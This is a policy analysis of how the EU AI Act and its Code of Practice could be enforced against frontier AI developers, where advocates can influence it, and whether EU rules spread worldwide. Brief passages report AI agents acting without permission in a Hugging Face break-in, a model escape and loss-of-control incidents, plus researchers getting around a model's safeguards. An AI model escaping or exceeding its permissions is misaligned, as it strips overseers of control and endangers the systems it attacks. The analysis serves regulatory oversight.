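A small regulator can be effective if companies fear what it might do. A developer that lost access to the EU would lose sales in 27 countries, and competitors could take its customers there. *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights*, a EUalive opinion piece by three analysts at the Center for the Study of Democracy, describes the single market and its rules as Europe's main levers over models built elsewhere. On this view, the AI Office does not need to test every model because each company has a strong reason to avoid being the first one punished.

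How well this works depends on what the company has to give up. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer earns €4 billion a year in the EU, so a six-month exclusion would cost it €2 billion. If fully answering an information request costs €5 million in staff time and legal fees, and refusing creates even a 1% chance of exclusion, the expected loss from refusing is €20 million, so it makes sense to answer. But if the AI Office wants the company to delay a major release for more safety work, and the delay costs €400 million, the company gains by agreeing only if it thinks refusing carries more than a 20% chance of exclusion. Fear of fines and reputational damage would lower that threshold, but the company would still have more reason to answer the request than to delay the release. In the earlier expected-value model, E, the chance of enforcement, is therefore higher for a duty to disclose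 information than for a duty to delay or change a model.

The opposing view is that the Commission would not dare to exclude a leading model. EUalive cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted two notable AI models from Europe in 2025, against 50 from the United States and 30 from China. The Next Web notes that Europe has no industry-leading alternative. If the Commission withdrew a model that hospitals, banks and software companies relied on, many European users would suffer immediately, and the US government might retaliate. A developer that knows this has less reason to take Regnier's warning seriously. Cornelißen also considers a recall unlikely, though no longer unthinkable.

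The Commission can act against one company while its competitors continue to sell in Europe, so this argument is weaker than it would be if the Commission had to choose between accepting every American model and losing all of them. Losing one company's models would be a smaller loss, at least for customers who can switch easily. The Commission can also restrict a model without removing it completely, which Cornelißen thinks could mean that some versions or functions are unavailable in the EU.

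Exclusion is also easier to threaten before a model's release than afterwards, because European businesses do not yet depend on the model. The developer would lose expected sales, but no hospital would have to replace software it already used. To act before release, the AI Office would need to notice a problem early and have enough evidence for interim measures. It might have little time to do so, because signatories to the Code do not have to send their full Model Report until release.

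The threat is much weaker against developers that earn little in Europe. It is also weaker against those that let people download their models, because a recall cannot remove copies already downloaded. The Chinese developer Moonshot, for example, lets people download Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. The Commission could still try to stop companies from offering such a model in Europe.

The EU has shown that it is willing to punish large technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported that it had fined them billions of euros in the week before the AI Office's powers began. These fines are better evidence that the Commission would fine a developer than that it would exclude one from the EU market, because a fine does not take a product away from European users.

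The evidence since August is consistent with the threat of enforcement getting companies to cooperate when it costs them little revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents, and ENISA has gained access to their models. Other motives could also explain this. Both companies had reported incidents before the enforcement powers began, and both had reason to reassure customers after embarrassing security failures. Their first disclosures also did not satisfy the AI Office. The Commission has not yet publicly asked either company to do anything that would cost it a lot of revenue, such as delaying a release or removing a capability.

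## Where advocates can still influence the AI Act

The AI Act leaves many decisions to the Commission, so advocates can still change what frontier developers have to do without persuading lawmakers to amend it. They can also influence which models the AI Office examines and how much money it has. Article numbers in the table refer to the AI Act as adopted in 2024, except for the budget, which is set under the EU treaties.

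| Opening | Legal basis | Who decides | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Article 56 | The AI Office organises updates; each company chooses whether to sign | Review due by about July 2027 |
| Commission guidelines | Article 96 | The Commission | None fixed in law |
| Systemic-risk threshold and criteria | Articles 51, 52 and 97 | The Commission; Parliament or the Council can block a change | Any time; the current power runs to August 2029 |
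| Alerts from the Scientific Panel | Articles 68 and 90 | The panel issues an alert; the AI Office decides how to respond | Any time; members' terms end in June 2028 |
| Advisory Forum | Article 67 | The Forum advises, usually on topics the Commission proposes | At least two meetings a year |
| AI Board | Articles 65 and 66 | Representatives of the member states | Meeting in early March 2027 |
| Complaints and whistleblowing | Articles 87 and 89 | The AI Office | Any time |
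| Technical standards | Article 40 | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | High-risk rules begin in December 2027 |
| EU budget for 2028 to 2034 | Article 312 of the EU's treaty on its functioning | National governments unanimously, with Parliament's consent | Starts on 1 January 2028 |
| Reviews of the Act | Article 112 | The Commission reports; Parliament and the Council can then legislate | August 2028 and August 2029 |

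### Updating the Code of Practice

The Code contains most of the detail on how developers should manage catastrophic risk. The European Commission has committed the AI Office to reviewing it at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027, counting from publication. The Office can start earlier if the technology or the risks change. Signatories decide whether to sign each new version and can withdraw at any time.

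Companies can therefore demand changes by hinting that they will not sign the Code, as they could in 2025. But refusing is now riskier, because the AI Office can fine a non-signatory that does not meet its duties in some other way. The Commission has also warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and model access.

The choice of drafters may matter more than any single clause, because specialists in AI safety wrote much of the first version. Advocates could ask the AI Office to appoint independent chairs again through an open call and to publish the minutes of its meetings with companies. Signatories already have their own channel, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. On 17 July 2026, the Taskforce discussed how to carry out the safety and security measures, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety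 and copyright obligations*. By the time a public consultation opens, companies and officials may already have agreed on what a clause means in practice.

Advocates will need precise requests. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* offers nine recommendations on biological risks alone. Developers currently test for these risks with different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes it hard for the AI Office to compare models. They also pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users a version of a model that may carry different risks from the public one. A common reporting format would take developers little effort and let officials spot a company whose tests were unusually weak.

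The AI Office can also clarify the existing Code without asking anyone to sign again. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report distinguishes four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and gives companies a detailed checklist. Advocates could ask for similar reports on vaguer commitments, such as the one on what counts as an acceptable risk. A company could ignore a checklist more easily than a clause it had signed, but it would then have to explain why its own approach was adequate.

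### Guidelines and the compute threshold

Guidelines tell companies how the Commission interprets the Act. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission would find it hard to excuse a company from a duty that its own guidelines describe. In 2025, the Commission consulted on its guidelines for general-purpose models. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a forum post addressed to safety researchers, pointed out that experts anywhere in the world could comment. That included American researchers who could never work for the AI Office. The Commission first proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if its training used more than 10^22 operations, then raised the threshold to 10^23 in the final guidelines. The draft was clearly open to change, although this change released smaller developers from the rules and did nothing about the most capable models.

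For catastrophic risk, the most useful thing advocates can ask the Commission to clarify is when the Act covers unreleased models, which is still unclear. Its guidelines could state that a model counts as placed on the market once European staff use it in their daily work, and explain when testing stops being exempt. They could not extend the Act to a model used only in California, because guidelines can only interpret the law.

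The Act's rules on incident reporting have a related gap. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that developers may not have to report future incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so an escape that a developer stops before it causes harm might not count. Advocates could ask for guidelines that interpret the definition broadly, and for a new commitment in the Code to report near misses.

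Article 96 lets any member state request an update to existing guidelines. An advocate who gets no answer in Brussels can therefore try to persuade a national ministry to make the request.

Changing the compute threshold requires a delegated act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under powers lawmakers gave it. The Commission consults national experts and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comments. The measure takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The same procedure applies to changes to Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission considers when it designates a model that falls below the threshold, such as the model's results in capability tests and its number of business users.

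Advocates have reason to be careful about requesting a higher compute threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested raising it, but developers would also welcome that, for different reasons. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold to 10^26 and changed nothing else, a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would no longer be classified automatically. A safer request would combine a higher threshold with new criteria for capabilities such as automating AI research or breaking into computer systems.

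### Prompting an investigation

The AI Office has too few specialists to watch every model closely, so outside evidence can affect which ones it examines. The most formal way to provide it is a qualified alert, which the Scientific Panel can send to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for concern. The Commission may then investigate, but it does not have to.

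Officials also take input from the panel when it has not issued an alert. Its members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At that meeting, on 23 November, the AI Office invited members to propose topics for future work. The panel is already planning work on loss of control, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

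Outsiders cannot easily join the scientific panel before 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can have at most 60 members, with no more than three from any country and at least 80% from the EU and European Free Trade Association countries. But many members already know the field. The University of Cambridge lists five current or former researchers from its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Charlotte Stix. A safety organisation that finds a dangerous capability in a released model could send panel members a short technical report explaining how to reproduce the result. This would probably be more persuasive than a general warning, because the panel's alerts have to concern a particular model.

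Complaints are less promising. Article 89 gives downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. Such a company may have useful evidence, for example if the developer hid a known flaw, but it depends on the developer for access and prices. Advocacy groups do not have the same right, though one that released a simple app built on the model could arguably claim it. The AI Office might not take that complaint seriously. Anyone can complain to a national authority under Article 85, but those authorities mostly supervise AI systems and cannot enforce the duties on general-purpose models.

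Whistleblowers can reveal much more, particularly about models that only employees can use. Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower protection law to reports of breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has a confidential online channel for them. The protection is strongest for people who work in the EU. An engineer in San Francisco who reported a secret training run to the AI Office would still depend mainly on American law if the company fired or sued them. Advocates could pay for independent legal advice, publicise the channel among developers' staff, and ask the Commission to explain how it will protect sources outside Europe.

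### Advisory bodies and national governments

The Advisory Forum is the broadest of the Act's official bodies and probably the least powerful. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that it has 174 members, drawn from academia, civil society and industry. The call for members closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint them until June 2026. By then, civil society groups had complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.

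In November 2026 the Forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial views. The AI Office then asked members to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Safety advocates have good reason to prefer agents because the Hugging Face incident involved agents acting without permission. Members could use that discussion to recommend limits on what an agent may do during testing. However, the Commission can ignore their advice, and 174 people with opposing interests may struggle to agree on anything specific.

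The AI Board has more influence over frontier developers because it assesses whether the Code of Practice is adequate. It can also advise the Commission on guidelines and reviews of the Act. Its next meeting, expected in early March 2027, will be the first under rules that let it elect a chair for two years, according to Uuk. Much of its November agenda concerned other matters, including AI literacy and national test programmes for new products, but members also heard about technological developments and a proposed European strategy for transformative AI.

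Advocates can reach the Board through the ministry or regulator that represents their country. In a small member state, this may mean persuading one or two officials. Advocates could ask the representative to oppose a weaker Code, request clearer guidelines on internal deployment, or offer national experts to help the AI Office test models. One country cannot decide for the other 26, but a written request from a government is harder to ignore than a letter from a non-profit.

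### The open letter of November 2026

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three non-profits that work on AI governance, took their case to national leaders in an open letter to the European Council. Two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, along with researchers including Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist. They argued that systemic risk had changed sharply in 2026, as models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and attacked European computer systems in loss-of-control incidents. As Uuk summarises it, the letter makes three main requests:

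- The Commission should fully enforce the Act and the Code, and follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.
- The EU should build the capacity to verify what developers report, including their compute use and test results.
- European leaders should support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

National leaders can help with these requests to different degrees. The Commission enforces the Act independently, so they do not direct individual investigations. But public support from several governments might make the Commission less afraid of the political repercussions of acting against an American company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to strengthen AI regulation,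 partly because of possible economic and geopolitical harm.

Leaders have more direct control over the capacity to verify claims, because they negotiate the EU's budget. This request also addresses a basic weakness in the Act. A model is presumed to fall outside the strictest rules if its developer reports using 9 × 10^24 operations to train it, and inside them if the developer reports 1.1 × 10^25. If the AI Office cannot check the figure, it has to trust the developer, which has the most to gain from a low estimate.

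Outside evaluators could do some of the checking. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent they should be, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Advocates could ask the Commission to turn those discussions into minimum standards, so that a developer could not choose a friendly evaluator with little experience.

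### Money for the AI Office

Negotiations over the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget are the main chance for several years to fund a larger regulator. If the AI Office hired 100 more specialists at €150,000 each per year, they would cost €15 million a year, or €105 million over the seven-year budget. That is about 1.4% of the roughly €7.6 billion that the current seven-year budget gives the Digital Europe Programme.

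With more money, the AI Office could hire contractors, buy computing power and pay for independent tests, though it would still have to follow EU rules on pay and citizenship when hiring staff. Advocates could ask for a separate budget line for evaluating frontier models, because officials could otherwise spend a general increase on promoting AI.

Advocates face competition for the money. On 15 October a group of entrepreneurs and scientists published *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (The54, 2026), an open letter to the same leaders backed by 59 people. Its first priority is "Simplification over Suffocation", and the others include investment and support for European technology companies. The letter warns that anything missing from this budget will not exist before 2035. That is a reasonable concern for large investment programmes, but it matters less for the AI Office, because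 Parliament and the Council also agree a budget every year and can add staff then.

At a summit in Dublin in November, EU leaders heard both sides when they met Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has warned about its dangers, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). Both sides may find a request for money to test models easier to accept than a new duty, because it costs European companies nothing directly.

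### Reviewing the law itself

Only Parliament and the Council can change the Act's main articles, for example to cover every internal use of a frontier model or require a licence before training. The Commission must assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. It must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and propose amendments if it finds them necessary.

These dates are late for anyone who expects dangerous systems soon. If the Commission proposed an amendment in August 2029 and negotiations took as long as they did for the original Act, lawmakers would adopt it in 2032. They can move faster, as they did with the AI Omnibus. However, reopening the Act also gives companies a chance to weaken it. Some MEPs do not want to wait for the reviews and have proposed adding liability rules that would help victims of harmful AI claim compensation. Advocates could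 prepare by collecting cases in which the AI Office wanted to act but lacked the power, since these would be more persuasive in 2028 than arguments about what might happen.

### Openings that mostly concern high-risk systems

Several of the busiest consultations have little to do with frontier developers. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for fundamental rights impact assessments. Certain organisations will have to complete these assessments before using high-risk AI, such as systems for deciding who gets a loan. The template could protect many people from unfair treatment, but it would not require developers to secure their models or test them for dangerous capabilities.

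Technical standards have a similar limitation, because the committees set up for the Act by the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, work mainly on high-risk systems. Members usually join through a national standards body and attend meetings for years. Standards for AI that controls power grids or other critical infrastructure could reduce the damage from some accidents. Standards would matter more for catastrophic risk if the Commission requested one for the most capable models, because companies could then show compliance by following it instead of the Code. The request would determine what the standard has to cover, so advocates could ask to take part before the Commission writes it.

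The Commission's yearly review of the lists of banned and high-risk uses also does little to reduce catastrophic risk. The same is true of the separate voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations have signed, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Safety advocates may still want to support human-rights groups on both, because they need each other's votes and signatures on other issues.

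### Competing with industry lobbyists

The strongest reason to doubt all these openings is that companies can use them too, and they have far more people. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, industry has 890 full-time lobbyists working on EU digital policy, and in 2023 it met senior Commission officials about AI seven times as often as civil society did. Many of the civil society groups were not working on catastrophic risk.

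The total of 890 exaggerates the imbalance on frontier AI, because those lobbyists also work on privacy, competition, online platforms and telecommunications. If a tenth of them worked on general-purpose models, those 89 could still be several times the number of safety advocates, but small groups can sometimes compete with that many lobbyists, particularly on technical questions that few people understand. One commenter on the 2025 forum post, whose organisation had supported the Code, disputed that AI safety was under-represented in Brussels and noted that respected governance researchers held almost all the chairs.

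The imbalance between companies and advocates also varies between openings. Companies have the advantage in the Signatory Taskforce, which advocates cannot join, and in standards committees, where they can afford to send staff for years. Their numbers matter much less when a whistleblower has documents, or on the Scientific Panel, whose members must be independent of developers. In a written consultation, a well-argued response from three specialists can be as useful to an official as one from a large company. For example, the Future of Life Institute submitted *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), which covers the procedure for cases about AI systems. That procedure affects how quickly the regulator can act.

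Advocates can also find unexpected allies. European companies that build on American models want to know about those models' flaws, so they may support stricter reporting. Axel Voss, a German MEP from von der Leyen's centre-right party, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

### Which openings deserve the most effort

The ranking below is a rough judgement of how much each opening could change what frontier developers do, relative to the resources an advocacy group would need to pursue it.

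| Rank | Opening | Likely effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guidelines on unreleased models and incidents | High | Low |
| 2 | Update to the Code of Practice | High | High |
| 3 | Evidence for the Scientific Panel | Medium to high | Low, if the research already exists |
| 4 | Support for whistleblowers | Unpredictable, but potentially high | Medium |
| 5 | Budget for testing and verification | Medium to high, from 2028 | High |
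| 6 | AI Board and national ministries | Medium | Low to medium |
| 7 | Threshold and criteria | Medium, and possibly harmful | Medium |
| 8 | Reviews of the Act | Very high if lawmakers agree, but late | High |
| 9 | Advisory Forum | Low | Low for members |
| 10 | Complaints by downstream companies | Low | Medium |
| 11 | Technical standards | Low for now | Very high |

Guidelines come first because a few weeks of legal and technical work could help settle whether the Act applies to the models that worry safety advocates most. A better Code could have a larger effect, but influencing it would take experienced staff for months, and companies could refuse to sign it. The EU budget ranks lower because 27 governments have to agree on it, and most care more about farming, defence and regional funding. It would matter more than the guidelines or the Code if a lack of staff turned out to be the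 main reason the AI Office had not gone beyond written questions.

The order depends on when advocates expect the danger to arrive. Someone who expects it within two years should move the budget and the reviews to the bottom and focus on guidelines, the panel and whistleblowers. If advocates have ten years, the 2028 and 2029 reviews become much more valuable, because only a change to the law itself could close the gaps that guidelines cannot.

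## Whether developers apply EU rules worldwide or only in Europe

Advocates who improve the AI Act's guidelines or its Code of Practice change what developers must do with the models they sell in Europe. Bradford expected such changes to spread when companies cannot easily make a different version for each market. AI only partly meets this condition, because a company usually sells the same trained model everywhere but can add different filters and features in each country.

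### A developer's three choices

A developer that faces a new EU duty can comply worldwide, comply only in Europe, or leave the EU market. The most profitable choice depends on four amounts:

- P is its yearly profit from the EU before it pays for the duty.
- C is the cost of meeting the duty for European customers.
- W is the extra cost of doing the same in the rest of the world, including lost sales.
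- S is the cost of keeping Europe separate, for example by maintaining a second version.

Complying worldwide earns the developer P − C − W, complying only in Europe earns P − C − S, and leaving earns nothing. The developer therefore leaves if P is smaller than C plus the lower of W and S. Otherwise, it complies worldwide if W is smaller than S, and only in Europe if S is smaller than W.

Suppose a developer earns €400 million a year in the EU. The next table looks at two duties separately, with invented numbers.

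| | Securing the model's weights | Filtering some requests |
|---|---|---|
| C, cost in Europe | €60 million | €10 million |
| W, extra cost elsewhere | €5 million | €50 million |
| S, cost of keeping Europe separate | €500 million | €3 million |
| EU profit less costs if it complies worldwide | €335 million | €340 million |
| EU profit less costs if it complies only in Europe | −€160 million | €387 million |
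| Best choice | Worldwide | Europe only |

Developers would find it hard to protect a model's weights from theft only in Europe. A thief needs just one copy of the file, so securing European data centres would achieve little if the same file were unprotected in Texas. The developer could limit the protection to Europe only by training a separate model for it. Filters, which are software that checks requests to the model, are easier to limit to Europe because the developer can switch them on or off depending on the user's location. If a filter would annoy customers elsewhere, the developer has a reason to use it only in Europe.

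This developer would stay in the EU under both duties, because meeting them in the cheapest way costs €78 million and leaves a profit of €322 million. A developer that earned only €70 million in the EU would leave.

As with securing a model's weights, one set of tests for dangerous capabilities covers every market where the company sells the model. But tests also take time. Suppose the developer earns another €1.6 billion a year outside Europe, and the EU's tests would delay a launch by four weeks. Waiting everywhere would cost it about €154 million in profit, and waiting only in Europe about €31 million. It might therefore launch elsewhere first and finish the tests before bringing the model to Europe. People outside Europe would then have the model before the tests were finished, though the developer would find it hard to ignore a serious danger in a model that Americans were already using.

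### Which duties are likely to travel

The table applies this test to the main duties on frontier developers. The judgements are rough because the cost of each duty varies between companies.

| Duty | Can a developer confine it to Europe? | Is it likely to travel? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Not easily, but it can delay only the European launch | Yes |
| Securing the weights | Only by training a separate model | Yes |
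| Mitigation through training | Only by maintaining two trained versions | Usually |
| Mitigation through filters and monitoring | Yes | Only if it costs little elsewhere or the company wants it anyway |
| Responsibility for risk inside the company | Partly, through a European subsidiary | Partly |
| Copyright rules for training data | Not easily, because one training run serves every market | Probably |
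| Model Reports and updates | Yes | Only the parts that the company publishes |
| Incident reports to the AI Office | Yes | No, although fixing the cause may help users everywhere |

Companies can therefore meet much of the duty to mitigate, which safety advocates value most, in Europe alone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards on a model the company released in June. Some come from training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Others are classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block such requests. Because the classifiers are separate from the model, Anthropic could in principle run them in some countries and not in others.

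A developer has a good reason not to limit its misuse filters to Europe, since an attacker could connect from a country without them. The AI Office could also argue that filtering only for European users would breach Article 55, which requires developers to mitigate systemic risks at EU level. A hacker who uses an unfiltered version in another country can still attack a hospital in Europe. No court has tested this argument, and a developer would probably reply that EU law does not govern what it sells in Brazil. If the argument succeeded, though, developers would find it much harder to confine filters against the worst misuse to Europe.

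The Code's Commitment 8 covers responsibility for systemic risk inside the company. According to the European Commission, management must also give the people who hold that responsibility enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides the legal responsibility by region, although the commitment looks hard to divide because the same managers usually make decisions about the same model. The framework names an Irish subsidiary as the EU provider of OpenAI's most capable models, and that subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". A separate American company is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI.

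Some duties may spread worldwide even though companies could confine them to Europe. OpenAI said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it was extending its labelling of AI-generated content from images to audio, and working on text, consistent with its commitments under the EU's labelling code. It mentioned no regional limit. An invisible watermark annoys users much less than a refused request, so W is low. By contrast, OpenAI's guidance tells customers to avoid the Act's prohibited practices "where the EU AI Act applies".

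### Who signed the Code, and why

Euronews counted about 26 early signatories in August 2025, but the European Commission listed only 21 full signatories in September 2026. The list does not explain the difference, though it still includes all the signatories that Euronews named. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta are not on it.

Companies had commercial reasons to sign the EU Code of Practice. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. OpenAI announced that it would sign in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, where it noted that EU countries were among its top markets for subscribers. Anthropic said the Code advanced principles it had long championed, which suggests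 that the company did not expect to change much.

Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). xAI objected to the chapters on transparency and copyright as harmful (Outlook Business, 2025), but it accepted the safety chapter, which requires companies to test and secure their most capable models.

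A signature shows that a company would rather comply than leave Europe, but not what it does elsewhere. A company that refuses to sign can also stay in Europe, where the Act still applies to it.

### Whether safety frameworks changed

Safety frameworks are better evidence because companies often write them for all their models. If the Code had changed how companies manage risks worldwide, their frameworks should have changed after July 2025 in ways no other law required.

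Companies were writing safety frameworks before the Code existed, and its drafters borrowed the practice from them, so the EU cannot take credit for it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, dates the first frameworks to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. METR counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

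The timing of later versions is a stronger hint of the Code's influence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with the policies of eight developers. Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind all issued new versions within eleven weeks of the Code's publication. But Meta published its version on 14 July 2025, four days before it refused to sign the Code, so a new framework does not prove that the Code influenced it. The comparison lists no framework for the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

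Harmful manipulation is a more useful test because it is one of the Code's four named risks and companies have not always included it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for models with powerful manipulative capabilities. The company had signed the Code that summer, but when it explained the new version, it credited work with experts and lessons from earlier versions and did not mention the EU. The threshold was still there in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

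Anthropic's documents fit EU influence more closely. When Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's law, it described the framework as covering cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but did not mention manipulation. By July 2026, its description included manipulation and said the framework served California's law "and other regulatory requirements". Those other requirements probably include the Code, though Anthropic did not name it as the reason for the change. Anthropic also has a separate voluntary policy for what it considers best practice, and the thresholds in that policy do not cover manipulation.

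OpenAI does name the EU in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. The framework serves both California's law and the Code, and it covers all four of the Code's risks. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and doesn't set risk levels for it as it does for the other three. It thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before release. The Code has therefore put manipulation into a document that covers OpenAI's models in both the US and Europe, but it has not yet produced a firm limit on manipulation.

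In the same document, OpenAI promises to reassess a model and update its Model Report if new evidence undermines the company's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable, but only for models "subject to the EU AI Act". OpenAI would learn about the danger everywhere if it reassessed a model it sells worldwide, but the legal promise would not cover a model it sold only in America.

OpenAI (2026) says that its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. This illustrates why a Brussels effect is generally hard to measure. The duties that spread most easily are cheap to extend, and companies may have chosen to do many of the same things without the EU. If so, a large value for G, the share of worldwide activity that follows a duty in the earlier expected-value model, would overstate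 the EU's influence.

EU law can still make existing practices harder to abandon. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy when competition increases, but a signatory that drops a test required by the Code must explain why to the AI Office. If the company uses the same tests for every market, customers outside Europe benefit too. This would be a de facto effect, though visible only when a company wanted to weaken its policy and did not.

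### Products that Europe received late or not at all

Several companies have already kept AI products out of Europe for a time, mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July. Before the EU launch, Ireland's privacy regulator said it had not received enough information about data protection.

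In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Regulation was probably not the only cause of the delay, because Apple was still adding support for languages such as French and German.

Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next Llama models that can process images as well as text in the EU, because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. It continued to offer text-only models in Europe. The most immediate dispute was about privacy. A month earlier, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta had paused its plan to train models on European users' posts.

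These explanations deserve some scepticism, since a company that blames regulation for a delay may also be lobbying to weaken it. The cases show that large companies will do without some European revenue for months. They are weak evidence of how companies will respond to the duties on frontier developers, which did not apply until August 2025. Google's and Apple's delays also ended with a European launch, so they look more like an obstacle to entering the market than a decision to leave it.

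### The American order of June 2026

The US government caused the most dramatic loss of access to a frontier model in Europe. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners doing defensive security work. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, not just Europeans, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

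The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable's safeguards. Officials feared that hostile actors would do the same, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic complied, though it replied that the technique had exposed no unique hacking abilities, since weaker models could find the same software flaws.

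On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses more coding requests that are harmless. Anthropic also promised the US government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

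This episode weakens a strategy that relies on Europe's market, because the EU's main threat is to deny companies access to its customers. A developer has less reason to fear that threat if the US government may cut off the same customers first. In the earlier example, a 25% chance of losing European sales for a year would reduce expected EU profit from €400 million to €300 million. The developer would still stay in Europe, because meeting both duties costs €78 million, but a company that earned little there might leave.

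The effect on the Commission could be larger. Its threat to exclude a single company is credible partly because competitors would keep serving European users, but an American export order could cover several companies at once. Commission officials might hesitate to impose a large fine, even in a strong case, if they feared it would provoke such an order. The June order had a different cause, and Anthropic's account does not link it to EU enforcement, but the order showed how quickly the US government can act.

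The United States may also decide which models reach Europe. If it barred an American company from selling its best model to non-Americans, the company would not be placing that model on the EU market, and the AI Act's duties might never apply to it. The model could still endanger Europeans if it escaped or someone stole it. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, warned that companies might face similar restrictions on future frontier models. Such restrictions would be easier to apply by location than by nationality, because online services can already block users by country.

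The new classifier is also awkward for supporters of the Brussels effect. A company could limit this kind of safeguard to one region, but Anthropic announced no such limit when it brought Fable back to users worldwide. The US government obtained this change in 18 days, whereas four months after the Commission's enforcement powers began, it had publicly sent developers only written questions.

There is also reason to think such controls will be limited. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and losing foreign customers gives a company a strong incentive to get an order lifted. Europe's market therefore still has some influence through the companies that want to sell there. But Anthropic regained access partly by working more closely with the US government, which gives American officials more say over the safeguards that Europeans receive.

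The order came two days after a group of European researchers published *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which Europe loses access to frontier models in 2029. *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) describes how the scenario divided people who work on AI policy. The researchers want Europe to build far more data centres, with American companies if necessary. Risto Uuk objected on safety grounds and pointed to the Code as a European success. Zach Meyers, of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, thought American-owned data centres would give false security and preferred to build on Europe's strengths in chip-making equipment. That equipment could give Europe leverage over developers even if they stopped selling there, but using it would be a matter of trade policy, over which the AI Office has no power.

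### Making European documents useful elsewhere

The EU could encourage companies to follow its rules without threatening to exclude them from its market. Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that Europe will gain most by making its compliance documents usable by other regulators. If one set of documents satisfied several governments, companies would adopt the European version to save work.

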